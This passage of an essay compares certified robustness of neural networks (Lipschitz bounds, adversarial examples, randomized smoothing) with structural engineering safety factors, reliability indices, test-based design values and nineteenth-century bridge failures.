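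The other reply is more useful to testers because it gives actual bounds. Many everyday programs are continuous, and some have small Lipschitz bounds. For example, if every number in a list changes by at most 1, every number in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. The list 3, 9, 5 becomes 3, 5, 9 when sorted, and the altered list 4, 8, 6 becomes 4, 6, 8. For a route planner that works on a network of N roads, if no road's length changes by more than a metre, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N metres.

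But a one-metre change may switch the route itself to entirely different roads. Whether a program is continuous therefore depends on which output matters to the user. Computer scientists have built tools that prove bounds like these almost automatically for many standard algorithms, though complete software systems are rarely continuous throughout.

### How steep trained networks are

The simple arithmetic in each layer of an image network is continuous, so the final scores are continuous functions of the input numbers. The label is not continuous, because it switches abruptly when one category's score overtakes another's. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), every ordinary network of this kind also has a Lipschitz bound, except those with attention layers, which let a language model relate each word to the others.

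Trained networks therefore look more like Parnas's continuous systems than like his software. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives a valid K, but the result can be very large. Fifty layers with a bound of 2 each give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The true slope is usually far lower, but nobody knows by how much. Networks also have the repetitive layout that made chips testable, but each copy of the basic unit has its own weights, so testing one unit reveals little about the next.

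Experiments show that the true slope can be very high as well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for tiny changes to a picture that would maximise a network's error, and found some that people could hardly see but that made the network give the wrong label (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). The same change often worked on a different network trained on different pictures, so the problem was not an accident of one training run. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

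Brau and colleagues measured the steepness around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A standard network scored the correct category for this picture 10.2 higher than the runner-up. Moving the picture a distance of about 0.07 in the worst direction erased that lead, so the slope was about 150. Spread evenly over all the colour values, that distance changes each one by about a third of a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

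Ordinary tests may not reveal steepness. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two simple networks that each classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although one had a Lipschitz bound of 15 and the other about 7,600. The network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes to the pictures.

Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large, so camera noise is unlikely to produce one. A network may therefore be reliable on nearly all the pictures close to a tested one. However, adversarial examples rule out the beam engineer's inference that success at one point guarantees success everywhere nearby.

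### Certified robustness

Researchers have tried to restore that inference. Many early defences were trained or tuned against known attacks, and better attacks then defeated them. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's label for a given picture.

One approach is to build the network so that its slope is low and known. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept the Lipschitz bound of every layer at 1 throughout training, so the bound of the whole network is also at most 1. Changing the picture by a distance r can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's, but the lead can shrink by at most √2 × r. Dividing the lead by √2 gives a radius within which the label can't change. This reverses the earlier derivation, using the distance to the limit and the steepest possible slope to calculate how large a gap one test can cover.

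Randomized smoothing works with any network, however steep. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. The procedure has three steps:

1. A program makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The network labels each noisy copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
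3. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and p is above 1/2, the answer stays the same for every picture within a distance R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve a point must be for a fraction p of the curve to lie below it. The same conversion links a bridge's failure probability to its reliability index. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the winning label, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If only 90% do, the radius falls to 0.64.

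The formula works because moving the picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The vote therefore can't change suddenly, even if the original network's answers do. In Brau and colleagues' version, Φ⁻¹(p) has a slope of at most 1/σ as the picture moves. The winning label keeps its majority until p falls to 1/2, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. At that slope, the picture must move a distance of at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p), with p measured at the original picture, before this happens.

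The program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues' method uses up to 100,000 copies per picture on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Certifying 50,000 pictures that way takes a graphics processor more than 1,500 hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that speeds up certification nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

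The number of samples also limits the radius, by the same 3/n rule that applied to bridges and surgeons. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.99997, which gives a radius of about 4σ. A radius of 8σ would require about 5 × 10¹⁵ copies, all with the same label. Getting a larger radius requires adding more noise, which hides details the network needs to recognise the picture.

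Hu and colleagues report these results for their best network on CIFAR-10, counting only pictures that the network labels correctly:

| Certified radius | The same distance spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 per colour value | Pictures correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guarantee) | 0 | 92.7% |
| 0.14 | 0.6 | 81.7% |
| 0.28 | 1.3 | 68.6% |
| 0.42 | 1.9 | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, their largest network, with two billion weights, classified 41.0% of pictures correctly and could certify 22.4% at a radius of 1. Methods that add noise do better there. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. But these methods' guarantees rely on sampling, so they can be wrong. Researchers usually keep the chance of error below 0.1%, which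 Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses.

These guarantees cover inputs that nobody has tested, and a new picture can get its own certificate. But they depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that classed a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although many adversarial examples lay within the stated radius. They also warn that a common way of calculating a layer's bound approaches the true value from below. If the calculation stops early, K comes out too low and the radius too large, much as an engineer who underestimates a load overestimates the safety factor.

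### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

A radius of 0.42 is tiny compared with the gaps between pictures. Two photographs that differ by 0.25 in every colour value are about 14 apart. Certificates for all the pictures in a test set would therefore leave almost everything between them uncovered. (Generalization bounds, which concern average error on new data from the same source, approach that problem differently.)

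The distance also measures the wrong thing for most practical purposes. Turning one black pixel white moves a picture by √3, or about 1.7, which is four times the largest radius in the table. If a cloud passes over the sun and every colour value drops from 0.50 to 0.45, the picture moves by 2.8. Neither change would make a person mistake a cat for a lorry. But a few faint pixels may be all that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 on a distant speed sign, and a label that stayed the same when those pixels changed would be wrong.

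Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that a label is stable. If the network has mistaken the 8 for a 3, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby picture. Researchers can leave such cases out of the count in a test set because people have already supplied the right answers, but nobody has done so for the pictures a network is given in use.

The distance between two tests of the steel beam was a difference in load, and mechanics explains why load is the quantity that matters. A comparable guarantee for pictures would need a distance that is small between pictures with nearly the same meaning and large between those with different meanings, and a proof that the network's output changes slowly with that distance. Pixel distance is popular largely because it is easy to calculate.

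Text raises a further problem because it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual Lipschitz bound therefore doesn't apply directly. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and its later calculations are continuous in those numbers, but most of the values between tokens don't correspond to any text, like the parts of DeMillo and Lipton's curve between the dots.

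Even for those numbers, a useful bound is hard to get. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound because they multiply parts of the input by each other, and the slope of such a product grows without limit as the numbers grow. Newhouse and colleagues modified the layers and trained a small language model with a bound below 10. It predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model of similar size. When they loosened the constraints enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The actual slope is probably far lower, since the numbers inside the model stayed small, but that bound is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

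Researchers can instead measure the distance between two texts by counting edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained text classifiers with a known Lipschitz bound for this distance. On a collection of news articles, they could certify that the label would stay correct after any single edit for 38.8% of the articles, and after any two edits for 13.9%.

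That is useful protection against typing errors, at least when the task is to classify text as sport or business. But "the bridge is now safe to cross" and "the bridge is not safe to cross" are one edit apart, while "traffic can use the crossing again" paraphrases the first sentence and is dozens of edits away from it. A model guaranteed to give the same answer for the first two sentences would be wrong about one of them.

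## How a safety factor is set and what it absorbs

An engineer calculates the load at which a steel rod will fail from an estimate of the steel's strength, and nobody knows how heavy the worst load of the next 50 years will be. The safety factor has to cover both uncertainties. It can look crude beside the other calculations. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) opens with this contrast, noting that engineers calculate stresses to within 0.01% and then add a margin of 50% to 100%.

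### From one factor to several

Builders have always added spare strength, but explicit safety factors are fairly recent. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term dates from 1858. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

Engineers chose these numbers by judgment and adjusted them over time. In early twentieth-century Britain, the factor for the steel bars in concrete was 2.0. In 1939, because the war had made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for parts in bending and 1.8 for parts in direct tension. After the war, engineers decided that the lower factors had been reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both (Teichgräber 2024, *On the edge of structural code development*). American designers commonly kept stresses below 60% of the yield strength,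 which implies a factor of 5/3, or 1.67. Nobody knew what risk of failure that meant. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* calls it a value judgment based on experience. The approach works well as long as technology changes slowly enough for code writers to learn from failures.

A single factor also protects some structures better than others. Suppose two roofs must each carry 100 kN of snow. One is concrete and weighs 300 kN, and the other is light and weighs 50 kN. With a factor of 1.67 on the total load, the concrete roof can carry 667 kN, which leaves 367 kN for snow, about 3.7 times the design amount. The light roof can carry 250 kN, which leaves 200 kN, only twice the design amount. Engineers can estimate a roof's weight far more accurately than the next heavy snowfall, so the light roof is more likely to fail.

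The problem is worse when one load counteracts another. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) gives the example of a tall structure whose weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The design wind pulls one edge of the base upwards with 500 psi, leaving 100 psi of tension. The material can withstand 200 psi of tension, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, the pull becomes 600 psi and the tension reaches the material's limit. Engineers have traced the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this kind of design.

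Partial factors deal with both problems. Engineers multiply each load by a factor that reflects how uncertain it is, reduce the strength by another factor, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. The bureau's 1980 proposal multiplied a building's own weight by 1.2, snow by 1.6 and wind by 1.3. Where weight helps to hold the structure down, it multiplied the weight by 0.9 instead. The tall structure then faces 650 psi of tension and only 360 psi of compression, which leaves a net tension of 290 psi, so it fails the check. The same proposal would make the two roofs' margins much less unequal. Before any reduction for strength, the concrete roof would have room for 2.2 times the design snow and the light roof for 1.7 times.

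This still doesn't explain why the factor for snow should be 1.6 rather than 1.4 or 2. The engineer Alfred Freudenthal had argued since 1947 that such factors should be based on the statistics of load and strength.

### The reliability index

Consider, for example, the hangers of a suspension bridge, which are the vertical rods that hold up its deck. The hangers have an average resistance of 300 kN, and the heaviest load that one carries in 50 years averages 180 kN. The safety factor, measured between averages, is 300/180, or 1.67. Whether that is enough depends on the scatter in resistance and load, meaning the standard deviation of each as a percentage of its average.

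Call the resistance R and the load S, and assume that they are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) curves. The rod fails if R − S is below zero. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is μR − μS, the difference between the two means. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances, σR² + σS². Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the reliability index:

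β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the fraction of a normal curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives 10^(−β) as a rough estimate for β between 1 and 4.

If the strength scatters by 8% and the load by 15%, the standard deviations are 24 and 27 kN. Then β is 120/√(576 + 729), or about 3.3, and the probability of failure is about 4.5 in 10,000. If both scatters double, the averages stay the same and the safety factor is still 1.67, but β falls to about 1.7 and the probability of failure rises to about 5%.

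The formula also shows how much extra steel uncertainty requires. To reach the Eurocode's usual target β of 3.8, the hanger with low scatter needs a factor of about 1.8 and the one with doubled scatter needs about 3.3. If a steelworks made its product more uniform, halving the scatter in strength from 8% to 4%, β would rise from 3.3 to about 4.1 without adding any steel to the average rod.

In this model, no safety factor can compensate for too much scatter in strength. Making the rod thicker raises its average strength, but the standard deviation rises in proportion. As the factor grows, β approaches 1 divided by the scatter in strength, so β cannot reach 3.8 if the scatter is above about 26%. This limit is partly an artefact of using a normal curve, which extends below zero and so gives the rod a small chance of negative strength that extra thickness can't remove.

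Engineers often use a lognormal curve instead, which never goes below zero. For moderate scatter, the National Bureau of Standards gives the approximation

β ≈ ln(μR/μS) / √(VR² + VS²)

where VR and VS are the two scatters. The required factor is then e raised to the power β√(VR² + VS²). It keeps growing as the scatter grows, but it always exists. With the scatter in load fixed at 15%, reaching a β of 3.8 takes these factors:

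| Scatter in strength | Factor needed, normal curves | Factor needed, lognormal curves |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 16% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 30% | none is enough | 3.6 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for well-controlled steel. It can matter more than anything the engineer has measured when the material is highly variable, because the engineer can't tell from a few dozen tests which curve is right so far from the average.

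### How code writers choose the numbers

Code writers normally calculate β for designers and turn the result into partial factors. BSI's 2002 edition of the Eurocode divides the target β between strength and load. The design strength lies 0.8β standard deviations below the average strength, and the design load lies 0.7β standard deviations above the average load. For a β of 3.8, those distances are 3.04 and 2.66 standard deviations.

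The hanger with low scatter therefore has a design strength of 300 − 3.04 × 24 = 227 kN and a design load of 180 + 2.66 × 27 = 252 kN, so it fails the check. To pass, it would need an average strength of about 333 kN, which is a factor of 1.85. The direct formula required only 1.79. The result here is slightly higher because 0.8 and 0.7 are fixed values used for many kinds of structure.

In the simple method Vrouwenvelder describes, a partial factor is the ratio between a design value and a characteristic value, which engineers can look up. The characteristic strength is usually the value that only 5% of specimens fall below, here about 261 kN, so its partial factor is 261/227, or 1.15. If the characteristic load is the average, its partial factor is 252/180, or 1.40. An engineer who applies these two factors gets roughly the intended reliability without using probability theory.

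Someone still has to choose the target. In 1980, Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues at the National Bureau of Standards based theirs on existing practice. They calculated β for ordinary beams, columns and walls that met the American rules of the time. It was typically about 3.0 for the structure's own weight combined with snow or with people and furniture, 2.5 when wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then chose load factors that would produce those values more consistently. On a normal curve, the three values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25 over 50 years.

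The team did not raise the earthquake figure to match the others. It might have been low because the simplified earthquake calculations overstated the danger, or because buildings really were less safe against earthquakes, and the team left the profession to debate which. So calibration made the old judgments more consistent without testing whether the overall level of safety was right. According to Teichgräber, code writers still typically set the target at the average reliability of current designs, with some structures above it and others below.

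The bureau's figures were for buildings, but American highway engineers later took the same approach to bridges. NIST says its influence also reached Canada, Japan, Australia and Europe. The new generation of European rules still includes an annex on reliability analysis and calibration. The British edition, BSI's *Eurocode* (2023), will fully replace the older rules on 30 March 2028.

In theory, the target should also depend on the cost of extra safety. The best design minimises the construction cost plus the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, so the target should be higher when extra strength is cheap. Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode adjusts its targets for the consequences of failure but not for the cost of preventing it, and concludes that code writers have not solved this problem.

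### Storms that nobody has recorded

For the load side of the calculation, engineers have to estimate rare events, usually from records too short to contain them. The National Bureau of Standards describes the usual American design wind as the speed with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, known as the 50-year wind. The name is misleading because the chance of exceeding that speed at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

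To estimate it, engineers take the highest wind speed from each year on record and fit a curve to those yearly maxima. A common choice is the Gumbel curve, which has a longer upper tail than a normal curve. There is a mathematical reason for this choice. The largest of many independent values tends towards one of a few standard shapes, much as the sum of many values tends towards a normal curve, and Gumbel's is one of them. It also fitted the records of storms outside the tropics in the studies on which the bureau relied. For yearly maxima with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the T-year wind is

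x = μ + 0.78σ × [−ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)) − 0.577]

Suppose the yearly maximum wind speeds in a site's 30-year record have a mean of 25 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3. The Gumbel formula gives a 50-year wind of 32.8 m/s and a 1,000-year wind of 39.8 m/s. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 31.2 and 34.3 m/s. The estimates differ by only 1.6 m/s for the 50-year wind, whose return period is not much longer than the record, but by 5.5 m/s for the 1,000-year wind. Since wind force grows with the square of wind speed, the Gumbel estimate of the 1,000-year wind implies about 35% more force.

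The record may also be unrepresentative. If the true standard deviation is 3.5 m/s rather than 3 m/s, the 50-year wind rises to 34.1 m/s and the 1,000-year wind to 42.3 m/s.

The load factor absorbs some of this error. Multiplying the wind force by 1.3 equals raising the wind speed by 14%, from 32.8 to 37.4 m/s. On the Gumbel curve, that is about a 350-year wind, which still has a 13% chance of occurring in 50 years. The structure's reserve strength has to cover the rest of the error.

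This extrapolation depends on the future resembling the past. A changing climate can shift the whole curve, and records of ordinary storms are little help in predicting hurricanes at a site that has not yet had one. The engineer has less to rely on here than when calculating the stress in a beam, because extreme value theory gives a plausible shape for the tail but no law of mechanics determines where the tail lies.

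Designers also have to combine several rare loads. Adding the worst wind to the heaviest snow would usually be wasteful, because the two seldom occur together. The bureau used Turkstra's rule, a rule of thumb that the worst combination occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at their ordinary-day values. The rule can underestimate the danger when two loads are likely to peak together or when two nearly maximal loads coincide, but its results are often close to those of more elaborate calculations.

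### What a few tests are worth

When engineers can break only a few specimens of a new product, Annex D of BSI's 2002 Eurocode sets out how much strength they may assume. If the tests give an average strength m, and V is the standard deviation divided by that average, the design value is m × (1 − kV), before any correction for differences between the tests and the real structure. Here k is the number of standard deviations by which the design value must fall below the average.

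With unlimited tests, k is 3.04, the same distance as in the hanger calculation, and about one specimen in 1,000 would be weaker than the design value. With fewer tests, k is larger, because the average might be wrong. It is larger still if the engineer has to estimate the scatter from the same few specimens, which may have come out alike by luck. The last two columns below show the design value for a scatter of 10%:

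| Number of tests | k, scatter known beforehand | k, scatter unknown | Design value, scatter known | Design value, scatter unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.36 | not allowed | 56% of average | none |
| 2 | 3.77 | not allowed | 62% | none |
| 4 | 3.44 | 11.40 | 66% | below zero |
| 5 | 3.37 | 7.85 | 66% | 22% |
| 6 | 3.33 | 6.36 | 67% | 36% |
| 10 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 68% | 55% |
| 30 | 3.13 | 3.44 | 69% | 66% |
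| Unlimited | 3.04 | 3.04 | 70% | 70% |

An engineer who already knows the scatter learns as much from 4 tests, by this measure, as a colleague who doesn't know it learns from 30. Even a single test with known scatter justifies a slightly higher design value than ten tests without it. With four tests and unknown scatter, the formula gives a negative strength, so the product would be useless for design. (A lognormal curve would allow about 32% of the average, another sign of how much depends on the assumed shape.)

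Knowledge of the scatter usually comes from earlier tests on comparable products, and BSI leaves engineers to judge which products are comparable. It recommends using a cautious upper estimate of the scatter where possible. An engineer without this knowledge must assume a scatter of at least 10%, however closely the specimens agree.

Annex D also requires engineers to write down, before testing, how they expect the specimens to fail. If the results differ significantly from the prediction, they have to look for an explanation, which may mean more tests or a change to the theory. The results apply only to the kinds of specimen and load tested, unless previous tests or a theoretical basis justify extending them. The table therefore allows for uncertainty about the scatter, but not for a failure mode that the tests didn't cover.

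### Loading the finished structure

Engineers can also run a proof load test, in which they load a finished bridge well above its everyday traffic and see whether it holds. If it does, its strength is at least equal to the proof load, so they can rule out the lower strengths it might have had.

Suppose engineers load the low-scatter hanger to 260 kN and it holds. Before the test, there was about a 5% chance that its strength was below 260 kN. Ruling out those lower strengths reduces the probability of failure from about 4.5 in 10,000 to about 0.8 in 10,000, which raises the equivalent β from 3.3 to nearly 3.8. Increasing the rod's average strength by about 7% would have had the same effect on its probability of failure.

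A lower proof load would have been much less useful. A test at 220 kN, well above the average worst load of 180 kN, reduces the calculated probability of failure by only about a tenth, because hardly any rods of this type are weaker than that. A proof load is informative only if it is high enough that a weak structure might fail, and at 260 kN about one rod in 20 would break.

An engineer can draw a much stronger conclusion from a proof load than from the count of safe crossings discussed earlier. In that count, each crossing is one success, whatever the vehicle weighed. A proof load is also a single success, but mechanics lets the engineer extend the result to every lighter load in the same position. The test also covers mistakes that no design calculation includes, such as a missing bolt or the wrong grade of steel.

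Vrouwenvelder calls the proof load the "ultimate test" but warns engineers to consider what remains uncertain. The load may be in the wrong place to reveal a weakness. Rust and fatigue can reduce the strength after the test, and a brittle structure may come within a few per cent of failure without showing any sign. The test may also cause damage. The recalculated β for the hanger doesn't account for any of these possibilities.

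### Chances that can be calculated and dangers that can't

The strongest advocates of probability believe the safety factor covers only variation in load and strength. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the factor as a varying quantity, resistance divided by load, so any single value marks only the middle of its distribution. It therefore calls the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety.

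Hansson, a philosopher of technology in Stockholm, disagrees. By the standard account, a safety factor protects against five things:

1. loads heavier than expected
2. materials worse than expected
3. errors in the theory of a known failure mode
4. failure modes that nobody knows about
5. human error, for instance in the design

Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, although they have little or no data for the tails of the distributions. The other three involve mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the possibility that it is wrong.

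Hansson illustrates this with a shipbuilder who designs an "unsinkable" ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, so the money would do more good elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, with disastrous results.

A believer in probability can reply that this is just another probability. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has missed something that would sink one ship in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, and the lifeboats may be well worth their cost. Vrouwenvelder takes a similar view in principle, treating probabilities as degrees of belief that can cover ignorance as well as natural variation. But he concedes that in practice engineers handle overlooked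 dangers and human error separately, through quality control and robust designs in which local damage doesn't bring down the whole structure.

The dispute is over the 1%. It belongs in the calculation if engineers can support it, for example with a record of how often similar analyses turned out to be wrong. If they made it up, the final answer of one in 10,000 has no basis either. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both methods. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability. An earlier proposal, *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969), tried to combine the two by adding a judgment-based "uncertainty factor" to an allowable risk.

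Hansson is right that a factor can protect against a danger nobody calculated, but only if extra strength helps against that danger. Köhler's corroding cable still had a factor of 1.6 after ten years because it started with 2.6, although nobody had known what the extra strength would be needed for. A cable with half as much steel, corroding at the same rate, would have dropped below 1 after about three years.

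The error also has to be small enough for the safety factor to cover. If everything else is average, a factor of 1.67 covers a theory that overestimates strength by up to 67%. The old American formula for shear overestimated the failure load of the four-metre concrete beam at Toronto by a factor of 3.8, so an ordinary safety factor would not have covered the error.

Safety factors are even less suited to covering human error, because a misplaced decimal point can produce an error larger than any reasonable factor would absorb. For structures whose failure would have severe consequences, BSI allows designers to multiply the loads by a further 1.1, but it normally prefers other measures, such as having a separate organisation check the calculations and inspect the construction.

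Some of the protection comes from the standard formulas rather than the factor, because many of them are deliberately cautious. Teichgräber calls this reserve hidden safety. Code writers who calibrate their factors to past practice include its effect, whether or not they know its size. An engineer who later replaces a cautious formula with an accurate one but keeps the same factor may therefore produce a less safe structure.

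Safety factors can even work with very little theory. In 1954, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed taking the highest dose of a food additive that caused no harm in animals and dividing it by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for humans. Regulators still use this factor of 100, now often explained as 10 for differences between animals and humans times 10 for differences among humans. According to Hansson's *Safety Factors*, nobody knows exactly how much it reduces the risk, because nobody knows how the body responds to very low doses.

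The rule still requires a dose that regulators can measure and divide, and it assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) makes this assumption explicit. It presents such rules as practical methods for reaching a decision when information is short, not as definitions of what makes a decision right. Regulators can divide by 100 only if they have a measurable quantity that makes failure less likely as it falls.

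### Why a β of 3.8 is not a forecast

The Eurocode's failure probability of 7 in 100,000 is a notional figure rather than a prediction, partly because it omits human error and can depend on how engineers calculate it.

The National Bureau of Standards demonstrates this with a steel beam carrying a fixed load. The beam is safe if its bending strength exceeds the bending moment or, equivalently, if its yield strength exceeds the stress, since dividing both sides of the first condition by the section modulus gives the second. Yet an early method of calculating β gave 3.97 for one version and 4.28 for the other, which changes the probability of failure by a factor of about four. The method approximated the problem around the average beam, although the beams that fail are far from average.

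Later methods find the most likely combination of values that would cause failure and measure the distance to it. They gave 5.14 for the same beam no matter how the equation was written, but the answer still depends on the assumed curves.

Engineers can tolerate errors of this kind when they compare two similar designs, because the errors affect both in much the same way. With normal curves, β was 3.3 for the hanger with low scatter and 1.7 for the one with doubled scatter. With lognormal curves, the values are about 3.0 and 1.5. The probabilities change, but the hanger with low scatter is still safer, by roughly the same difference in β.

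β is less dependable for comparing very different designs. Suppose one hanger has a factor of 1.8 and a strength scatter of 8%, another has a factor of 4 and a scatter of 25%, and both carry a load that scatters by 15%. The first hanger has the higher β if strength and load follow normal curves (3.8 against 3.0), but the second has the higher β if they follow lognormal curves (above 4.7 against about 3.5). Engineers can't use β to tell which hanger is safer unless they have evidence about the weakest few rods in each group.

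## What happened to bridges when the theory was missing or incomplete

Many medieval bridges and cathedrals are still standing, though nobody could calculate a reliability index before the twentieth century. If trust in a structure has to rest on theory, the people who used these had no good reason to trust them. Early iron and steel bridges have a worse record, even though engineers by then knew a good deal of mechanics.

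### Stone that obeyed rules of proportion

Medieval builders worked from ratios. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes several such rules. One, from a late Gothic manuscript, sets the thickness of the walls at a tenth of the span of the vault over a church's choir, and the depth of the buttresses at three tenths of that span. Builders could use the same ratios for a chapel or a cathedral.

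Galileo's argument about size hardly mattered here, because the stresses in masonry are low. According to Heyman's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, a column of medium sandstone could rise 2 kilometres before its weight crushed the stone at the bottom, and a granite one 10 kilometres. Beauvais, the tallest Gothic cathedral, is 48 metres high to the top of its vault. Even the piers that hold up a cathedral's tower typically work at less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength, and flying buttresses at about a hundredth.

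A masonry arch is far more likely to fail because it has the wrong shape than because its stone is too weak. Its stones can push against each other but can hardly pull on each other, so the forces have to travel through the arch along a curve like that of a hanging chain turned upside down. If this curve fits inside the stonework, the arch stands (a version of the lower-bound theorem). If it doesn't, the joints open like hinges and the arch folds up. Tripling every dimension of the arch also triples the curve, so a curve that fitted before still fits.

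Huerta works out the sizes for a semicircular arch with a span of 18 metres. The thinnest ring that contains the curve is about 1 metre thick. An engineer who designed only against crushing, with a safety factor of 5, would add 80 millimetres to that. The stresses would be low, but the arch would still be on the verge of folding up. Traditional builders made such a ring about 2 metres thick, which gives a safety factor of 2 against folding. With the same sandstone and proportions, crushing would start to govern the design only at spans of about 128 metres, which is longer than the 120-metre span of the longest stone arch that Huerta lists, built in China in 1972.

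The critics can fairly count this as a success for experience. Heyman says builders found the correct shapes by trial and error, and they had been passing on numerical rules for some 2,000 years.

Even Heyman's explanation leaves out some failure modes, because it assumes that stones never slide or crush. *The Stone Skeleton* (Boothby and Coronelli, 2024) includes photographs of both at Milan Cathedral. It also describes vaults at Beverley Minster in England that have sagged by more than 10 centimetres, apparently because the buttresses rotated and the masonry slowly deformed. The old rules worked because builders kept using the same material in much the same forms, and because the main danger happened to depend on proportions. A builder who knew only the ratios could not have known which ones would still hold for iron.

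### Did one iron bridge in four fall down?

Computer scientists sometimes use nineteenth-century bridges as a warning. In a slide on the website of USENIX, a computing association, the computer scientist David Patterson says that a quarter of all iron truss railroad bridges failed. (A truss is a framework of bars arranged in triangles.) The slide gives no source for the figure. Patterson also asks what computing's version of a safety margin would be.

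The claim probably comes from a footnote in *The Great Bridge*, David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge. The blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020) quotes the footnote, in which McCullough wrote that about forty American bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". He meant bridges of every kind and added that highway bridges failed most often, but the claim was later narrowed to iron railway bridges.

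The number forty is older; the engineer George Vose gave it in 1887 in *Bridge Disasters in America*. He also wrote that more than 200 railway bridges had broken down in ten years, and that bridge builders thought at least 200 highway bridges had too, which adds up to at least forty a year. Vose did not say how many bridges Americans built. For forty to be a quarter of them, the whole country would have had to build only 160 a year, which seems too few because Vose wrote that large firms measured their output in miles.

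Invention & Technology's *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge* puts the number of iron bridges built in America between 1840 and 1880 at several thousand. If there were 4,000, and all 400 bridges that fell in Vose's ten years were iron, then one in ten iron bridges fell. But Vose also wrote that a dozen wooden bridges fell for every iron one, which would mean that only about 31 of the 400 were iron, or less than 1% of the iron bridges built. He was inconsistent, since he also blamed most highway failures on new iron bridges. The true share for that decade was therefore probably between 1% and 10%, and there seems to be no evidence that a quarter fell.

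Even the low figure, 0.8% of bridges lost every ten years, adds up to about 4% in fifty years, roughly 500 times the Eurocode's notional target.

### Sums that nobody did

Vose thought that most of these bridges fell because nobody had applied the theory that already existed. Engineers knew what load a square inch of iron could carry and how much a crowd or a locomotive weighed, so they could check a design mostly by division. But anyone in the United States could set up as a bridge manufacturer, and county officials who knew nothing about bridges bought the cheapest.

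The builders of one highway bridge tried to calm public fears by loading a 122-foot span with 58,000 pounds, less than a quarter of what they had guaranteed it would carry. It held, and the county commissioners were satisfied. The same company had tested a nearly identical bridge elsewhere with almost the same load. In less than ten years, that bridge fell under a single team and a little snow, which together weighed at most half as much as the test load. Vose wrote that five minutes of arithmetic would have been enough to show that it was unsafe on the day it was finished.

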